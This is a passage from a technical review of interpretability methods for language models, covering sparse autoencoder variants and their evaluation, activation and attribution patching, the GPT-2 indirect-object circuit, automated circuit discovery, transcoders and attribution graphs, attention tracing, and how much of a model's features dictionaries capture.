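$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(t) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value above the threshold passes through at full size. The penalty counts active latents rather than adding up their values, so it does not favor smaller values. That count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. An earlier design, the Gated autoencoder, also separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its value. Shi and colleagues report that at many sites the Gated autoencoder needed about half as many active latents as the original design for the same accuracy. But people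 did not find its latents clearly easier to interpret.

### Measured gains in 2025 and 2026

Penalising active latents can also distort what they represent. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake", so both should be active on "snake". Training can use one fewer active latent by adding the S direction to the snake latent and leaving the general one off. The general latent then has an exception that nobody would guess from its label. Researchers call this absorption.

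Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are designed to prevent it. The dictionary has an order, and training requires several nested parts of it to reconstruct the activation vector on their own:

$$L = \sum_j \|h - \hat{h}_{1:n_j}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_{1:n_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $n_j$ latents only. Some of these reconstructions exclude the later latents, so the early ones can't depend on specialised latents later in the list. On the open model Gemma-2-2B, this design cut a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05. It also lowered explained variance, the standard measure of reconstruction quality, by two percentage points. Shi and colleagues note that the design had no advantage in tests on board-game models, where researchers know more of the right answers.

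In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) kept the Matryoshka design but changed the training text. They masked 30 per cent of the tokens at random, replacing them with "...", so that words which usually occur together did so less often. With 20 active latents per token on Gemma-2-2B, the score for avoiding absorption rose from 90.8 to 94.6 out of 100, while explained variance fell by less than half a percentage point. Probes trained on the latents also did 2.4 points better on unfamiliar data. The benefit largely disappeared when more latents were active, and with 80 the absorption score was slightly worse than without masking.

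Dead latents have become less of a problem too. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that in ordinary autoencoders, many latents have encoder weights nearly perpendicular to their decoder direction. Its method forces the dot product of the two to equal one for every latent. If an activation vector is three times a latent's decoder direction, the encoder's weighted sum for that latent is then three, before any bias. In dictionaries of about 4,000 latents for two small open models, the share of dead latents fell from about 20 per cent to almost none. Reconstruction also improved, and dictionaries trained from different random starts were more similar.

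The method of Chaudhry and colleagues has a clearer drawback. It lowers the penalty on latents that are often active and adds a second penalty on squared values. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128 active latents per token, it left 39 per cent of latents dead, compared with 80 per cent for TopK, but its explained variance was only 0.47, compared with 0.66 for TopK. The TopK autoencoder was trained without the extra term that Gao and colleagues use against dead latents, so the result does not show an advantage over TopK at its best.

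### What the quality measures leave out

Papers on autoencoders usually report three numbers. Explained variance measures how closely the reconstructions match the original activations:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. Perfect reconstructions score 1, and an autoencoder that always returned the average would score 0. The second number, called $L_0$, is the average count of active latents per token. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents.

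The third number shows how well the language model works with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. Researchers splice $\hat{h}$ into the model, let the later layers run, and measure the loss on the next token. They often report it as a share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{H_{\text{spliced}} - H_{\text{zero}}}{H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $H_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when they replace the activations with zeros. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 per cent with their main dictionary and 94.5 per cent with their largest.

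This share can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because replacing the residual stream with zeros damages a model so badly. If the loss is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.3 with the reconstruction, the score is 97 per cent, even though a rise from 2 to 2.3 is a serious loss of ability. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent, but with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They consider that comparison more informative than the score.

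None of the three numbers measures whether the latents match the model's own features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with a latent for every possible direction. This dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with one active latent, but it would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

Real dictionaries show a milder form of the problem. Squared error gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder by Braun and colleagues that had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. Another autoencoder, which the team trained partly to preserve the model's output, had two latents for the same direction.

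Sparse autoencoders can be tested directly on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activation vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four designs all explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

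The ranking of the designs may not carry over to language models, whose features are correlated in ways that the features in this data were not. When all 3,200 features were equally common, for instance, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and BatchTopK recovered only three. But the experiment does show that autoencoders with similar reconstruction scores can recover very different shares of the features. Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random autoencoders score almost as well as trained ones on several standard tests for real models.

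The scale on which researchers measure an autoencoder's error can affect which features it finds. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied activations near a network's output layer, which amplifies some directions far more than others. If the layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error after scaling as an equal error in the second. In synthetic tests, undoing the amplification before training raised the average similarity between latents and true features from 0.50 to 0.84 when the features came from the unscaled space, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they came from the scaled space. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which case applies.

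To help fill these gaps, researchers use benchmarks that test the latents on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. One of them, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On this test, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than an ideal dictionary that Chanin built for synthetic data from the 4,096 true feature directions and their exact values. Another test, targeted probe perturbation, gave lower scores at one of its settings the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin recommends dropping both tests, so the gains on them reported in the papers on masking and aligned training are weak evidence of improvement.

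The most reliable test measured how well a few latents could represent named concepts across 113 datasets, but it distinguished poorly between close variants of the same autoencoder design. On most of the other tests, differences between similar autoencoders came mainly from random variation in training.

Board games are a middle ground between synthetic data and language. A transformer that learns to predict moves from chess transcripts has to keep track of the board, and researchers know the true position at every move. Karvonen and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, tried to rebuild the board from single latents that reliably indicated a piece on a square. Their best dictionary scored 0.85 out of 1. Linear probes trained on the same activations scored 0.98, and dictionaries from an untrained transformer scored 0.01. The autoencoders therefore found much of what the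 model had learned about the board, but less than the probes did. The comparison covers only properties that people listed beforehand, so it gives no information about other features.

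## How are circuits found?

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to work out which parts of the model affect which others. A dictionary of features does not include this information. The first circuits they described in language models consisted of whole attention heads, which they could study without a dictionary. Newer circuits consist of latents. The basic experiment for finding both kinds is to change one part of the model and measure what happens elsewhere.

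### Activation patching

Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". To find the parts of the model that this answer depends on, a researcher writes a second prompt with the same form but a different answer, such as one where Mary gives the drink. Activation patching then has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
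2. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output on the second prompt. The later layers recompute everything that follows.
3. Measure how much the prediction changed.

A common measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If the difference falls sharply, the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. A component with the same output on both prompts will show no effect, even if the model's answer depends on it, so the choice of second prompt limits what the experiment can find.

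Some researchers replace the activations with zeros or with an average over many prompts. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer activations from another prompt, because zeros and averages may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Patching requires a separate run of the model for each component on each prompt. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so patching every head on a thousand prompts takes 144,000 runs. *AtP* (2024) points out that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of components to test if researchers want to test small units.

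### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching estimates the effects without running each patch. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the first prompt, $a + \delta$ its activation on the second, and $M$ the measure of the output. The exact effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \delta^{\top}\,\nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ is the rate at which the output measure changes with small changes in the activation. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this rate for every component at once. So two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the components on a pair of prompts.

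The estimate treats a curve as a straight line. Suppose a head's output is a single number, 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the logit difference depends on it as $M(a) = 2a + a^2$. The exact effect of the patch is $M(0) - M(1) = -3$. The gradient is $2 + 2a$, which is 4 at the starting point, so the estimate is $-1 \times 4 = -4$, which overstates the effect by a third.

The estimate omits the quadratic term, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-1)^2 = 1$, and adding it gives the right answer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that this term makes up most of the error in practice and proposes a way to compute it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the example, the gradient falls steadily from 4 to 2, so its average is 3 and the estimate is again exact.

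Attention can cause much larger errors. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first has a score 5 higher than the second. The softmax function then gives the first token a weight of 0.993. If a patch changes the gap from 5 to −5, the weight drops to 0.007, a fall of 0.99. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0066, so the estimated fall is 0.07. Attribution patching can therefore miss an important head.

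Large errors in attribution patching may be limited to a few components. In tests on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. Researchers could patch those few exactly and use the estimates for the others.

### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from research on the best-known circuit in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences with the indirect object, the person who receives something. They generated examples from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy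 of only 79.7 per cent for the same model, probably because its scoring is stricter than a comparison of the two names.

For the second prompt, the team used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They also refined ordinary activation patching, which can't distinguish a head that affects the model's output directly from one that acts through another head. Their method, path patching, changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. They found the heads that affected the model's output directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input.

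The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same job by finding the token after the first "John" |
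| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", steer the name mover heads away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", find "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they find |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the main name movers are missing |

The circuit therefore works by finding the names, ruling out the repeated one and copying the one that is left.

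Wang and colleagues tested several of these descriptions separately. To check that name mover heads copy names, they took the model's representation of a name near the start of the network, passed it through the matrices that determine what the head writes, and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name was repeated and where it first appeared, and that the position mattered more.

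When the team removed all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads began to copy the name. A component can therefore be important even if removing it makes little difference. The team suggests that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

The circuit covers only the attention heads. Removing any one feed-forward layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail the task. The team left the role of these layers to later work.

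### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. To apply them, they left the circuit intact and replaced every other attention head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the full model.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

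Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the following should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Removing the same components from the circuit and the full model shows whether the circuit leaves out redundant parts. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit contains only one, the circuit may be perfectly faithful. But removing that copy from both the circuit and the model will break the circuit, while the model will still work because it has the other copy.

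There are too many subsets to try them all, so the team tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gap was small for both. They also searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time. This search found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails the strictest version of the test.

Minimality requires every head $v$ to matter in at least some situation. For each one, there should be a set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes the following large:

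$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Removing a single backup head changes little while the others are present, but may have a larger effect once the others are gone. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, which is a low threshold.

Faithfulness is not enough, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. The simpler circuit had no backup or negative heads and fewer heads of some other types, yet its gap from the full model was only 0.1. It was more faithful than the larger circuit, although the team could easily show that it was incomplete.

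If the model rules out the repeated name, as the circuit implies, repeating the correct name should cause mistakes. The team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last part of the prompt, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one in 23 per cent of examples, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors. The team acknowledges that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

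### Pruning connections automatically

Finding the indirect-object circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. Each component can affect any component in a later layer through the residual stream, so GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.

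ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take one edge that leads into the current node, and replace what it carries with the value from the second prompt.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's.
3. Delete the edge permanently if this distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise restore it.
4. After testing every edge into the node, move on to the next node.

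The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far, $e$ the edge and $\tau$ the threshold, the algorithm deletes the edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

With a threshold of 0.01, it would delete an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.100 to 0.104 and keep one whose removal raises it to 0.150.

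Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. One circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five types of component in the circuit.

ACDC did less well at finding the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. These heads lower the logit difference, and ACDC missed them when the team used that difference as the measure. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Its results on other tasks also varied with the measure and the replacement activations. The circuits identified by people are also an imperfect standard, since they may include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

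Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the edge-by-edge search with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge at once. They kept the edges with the largest scores. This recovered the circuits found by people better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, with far less computation. Attribution patching can't use the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its gradient there is also zero.

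On a task about completing documentation for Python code, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. The method can evidently pick out many of the right edges without accurate effect sizes. Syed and colleagues suggest using it to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results on the Python task.

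### Circuits made of latents

A circuit of attention heads shows where information goes, but each head or feed-forward layer may do many unrelated jobs on other text. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024 to get a more detailed description. They decompose the activations at many places in the model with sparse autoencoders and treat each latent as a component. If a latent has the value $z_i$ on the first prompt and $z'_i$ on the second, its estimated effect is

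$$(z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

This method applies attribution patching to latents instead of attention heads, and keeps the latents and connections with the largest effects. It gives a separate node to the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that this part stays in the calculation.

The connections in such a circuit are still hard to interpret. Thousands of neurons with nonlinear responses may lie between two latents in different layers, so the strength of the connection changes from prompt to prompt. Transcoders address this problem.

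A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so it approximates the layer's computation. Once it has replaced the layer, a latent affects later latents on the same token through fixed weights, with no neurons in between. These virtual weights do not depend on the prompt, and they raise separate questions about circuits that hold for every prompt.

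Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went a step further with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward part and of every later one:

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,h'_{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

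Here $h'_{\ell}$ is the residual stream that is the input to the feed-forward part of layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of that part's output. Training minimises the squared error of these estimates, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active latents.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits because models often strengthen the same signal over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read but may be less accurate. With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer circuit omits this interaction.

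The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest version for the research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent and an average of 88 active latents per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7 per cent and the average was 235 latents.

When the team replaced all the research model's feed-forward layers with the largest transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which left out the easiest ones. The result is impressive for such a drastic change, but a model whose top predictions differ from the original's half the time cannot be used directly to explain the original.

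### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt they study. It produces an attribution graph, which shows how latents influenced one another and the output on that prompt. They build it in five steps.

Researchers first replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's latents. They then freeze the attention patterns, so each head gives every token the same weight as when the original model processed the prompt, even if the latents' values change. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.

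The third step adds an error node for each layer and token, containing the difference between the feed-forward layer's true output and the transcoder's estimate. With these corrections, the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The fourth step calculates the edges. With everything else frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's activation function. The input to a latent $t$ is therefore a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

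$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = z_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the value of the earlier latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the linear connection, including any routes through the frozen attention heads. For example, suppose a Texas latent has three inputs. A Dallas latent has the value 3 and a connection of 0.5, a latent for the word "state" has the value 2 and a connection of 0.25, and an error node contributes 0.4. The total input to the Texas latent is then $1.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.4$. The Dallas latent supplies 62.5 per cent of this, and about 17 per cent comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

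The last step is pruning, because even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. The team takes the absolute size of each edge and divides it by the total going into its target, so that the shares add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If the Texas latent in the example supplies 40 per cent of the input to "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of $0.625 \times 0.4 = 0.25$. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence over paths of every length is

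$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers label the latents and group similar ones by hand.

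Anthropic released software for building these graphs on open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, several groups have since built their own versions. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours.

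### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the Dallas prompt, which Haiku completes with "Austin". The latents within a group vary more than its label suggests. The "capital" group includes four latents that respond most strongly to the English word and another that responds to words for a capital in several languages. The latents in the "Texas" group respond to different contexts related to the state. One latent in the "say Austin" group is active on landmarks in central Texas, but its relevant effect here is to raise the score for "Austin".

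The simplified graph has two main routes. In one, the Dallas latents, with some help from latents for "state", activate the Texas group. In the other, the "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then raise the score for "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group. There is also a shortcut straight from Dallas to "say Austin", which may reflect a simple association between the two cities.

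The graph describes the replacement model, so after choosing the labels and groups, the team tested the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group but hardly changed the Texas group. Suppressing the Dallas group made Haiku name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" group made it produce words that were not capitals.

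Replacing the Texas group with the one for California was the first of five such swaps:

| Group activated | Strength | Top prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | – | Austin | 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

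These swaps are the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain why activating the Georgia group produces "Atlanta". Swapping in places that are not US states took much stronger interventions, which suggests that their latents fit less naturally into this circuit.

In the swaps, the team set the Texas latents to minus twice their original value, because switching latents off often has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the effect is small because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

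Some of the agreement was also guaranteed. The interventions hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so up to that layer, one group's direct effect on another depends on the same weights that produced the graph and has to match the graph. The informative results are the effects further along the chain, especially the changes in the model's answer.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

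Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and measured the effect on the latents after it. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that graphs are a good guide to which connections matter.

The corrected replacement model is a worse guide to the original model's behavior many layers after a change. Researchers made the same change to both models and compared the results. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the size of the effect could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did not solve this problem and were slightly worse in some tests. A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output on ordinary text without using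 the same mechanism, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more faithful circuit.

The Dallas graph is also one of the successes, which made up about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

### Missing causes

An error node influences later nodes but has no incoming edges, so a chain traced back to one stops there, and the graph can fail to explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

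The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even though a latent's inactivity may cause an answer. For example, Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for familiar people and things suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers may need to know why the latents that promote declining were inactive. They can find such latents by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names, but only if they already suspect what to look for.

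Freezing attention removes a different kind of cause from the graph, which is whatever made the model attend to one word rather than another. If a prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally", which is the interesting part. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it found that option.

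Freezing attention may do little harm in one experiment and hide the main effect in another. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measured the effect of replacing a model's whole activation vector at one place, and found that 90 per cent of it remained when attention was frozen. But when researchers intervened along a single direction trained to have a large effect, the unintended effects came largely through changes in attention. For instance, a token with an attention weight of 1 per cent becomes important only after its attention score rises by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and a trained direction can produce such a change where an ordinary patch does not.

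### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover some of these missing causes. If the residual streams of the current token and an earlier one are sums of latent directions, the attention score between them is a sum over pairs of latents. A latent $i$ on the current token and a latent $j$ on the earlier token contribute

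$$z_i\,z_j\,(W_Q d_i)^{\top}(W_K d_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the latents' directions. Other terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. Researchers can rank the pairs and read the labels of the largest ones.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge in the graph. This is difficult with cross-layer transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and traced effects only between neighbouring layers, so each edge could pass through at most one attention head at a time. However, effects through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear with this method, so a connection may hold only for the prompt under study.

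In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as a name that followed "Aunt". When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" latents, and moving those latents to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes still obscured much of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

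The team also studied how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the question gave the right colour, and a different set did so when it gave a wrong one. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The team had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

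This method explains attention scores better than it explains attention weights. The softmax function calculates each token's weight from its score relative to the others, so a token may get a large weight because its own score is high or because the other scores are low. The researchers can see negative contributions to the other scores, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

Redundancy is a problem here too. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", the team had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of its attention heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones fail, like the backup name movers in GPT-2. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many to get the same effect.

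## How many features have been found, and how many are missing?

A circuit made of latents can contain only latents from its dictionary. If the model represents a property that has no latent, the property ends up in an error node or gets mixed into the latents for related properties. Researchers would like to know a dictionary's coverage, which is the share of the model's features that it contains. Nobody has measured coverage for a language model, because that would require a complete list of the model's features. Researchers have instead counted latents, checked dictionaries for particular concepts, and measured how much of the activations the latents fail to explain.

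### The largest dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sample of 10 million tokens to identify dead latents.

| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as its middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Only 7 per cent of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 are dead, so it has more live latents than Anthropic's largest. Gao and colleagues trained the OpenAI dictionary on 40 billion tokens, at a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

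No larger dictionary for a single layer seems to have appeared since 2024. Open releases have used smaller dictionaries but covered more places in each model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers in each model also have one with a million. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the Qwen3 models. The millions in the title are totals across dictionaries. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has three dictionary sites in each of its 28 layers, and 84 dictionaries of 65,000 latents make about 5.5 million.

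Dictionaries of a million latents also need less hardware than they used to. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, used low-precision arithmetic to fit a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU.

Adding up latents across layers overstates the number of features. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they got latents at different layers for roughly the same concept. Counts within one layer have a similar problem. Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. But larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

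### Checking for one concept at a time

The London boroughs came from a test of whether dictionaries contain particular concepts. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained each latent based on text that activated it, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would be too broad, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just specific enough.

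Only about 60 per cent of the boroughs that Sonnet could name passed the test with the largest dictionary. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test can miss a latent that ranks sixth or has a poor explanation. The test also covers only concepts that people thought to check.

In a stricter test, Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the best single latent in their chess dictionaries could classify each property of the board. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionary scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for dictionaries trained on an untrained transformer. The model clearly represented properties that had no good latent in the dictionary. The same dictionaries did much better at rebuilding the board, a test that let several latents contribute to one property, so the result depends heavily on whether each property is required to have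 its own latent.

### The frequency rule

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data, and checked which concepts had latents.

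In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. If $N$ is the number of live latents and $f$ is the concept's frequency per token, the rule is roughly

$$f \gtrsim \frac{1}{N}$$

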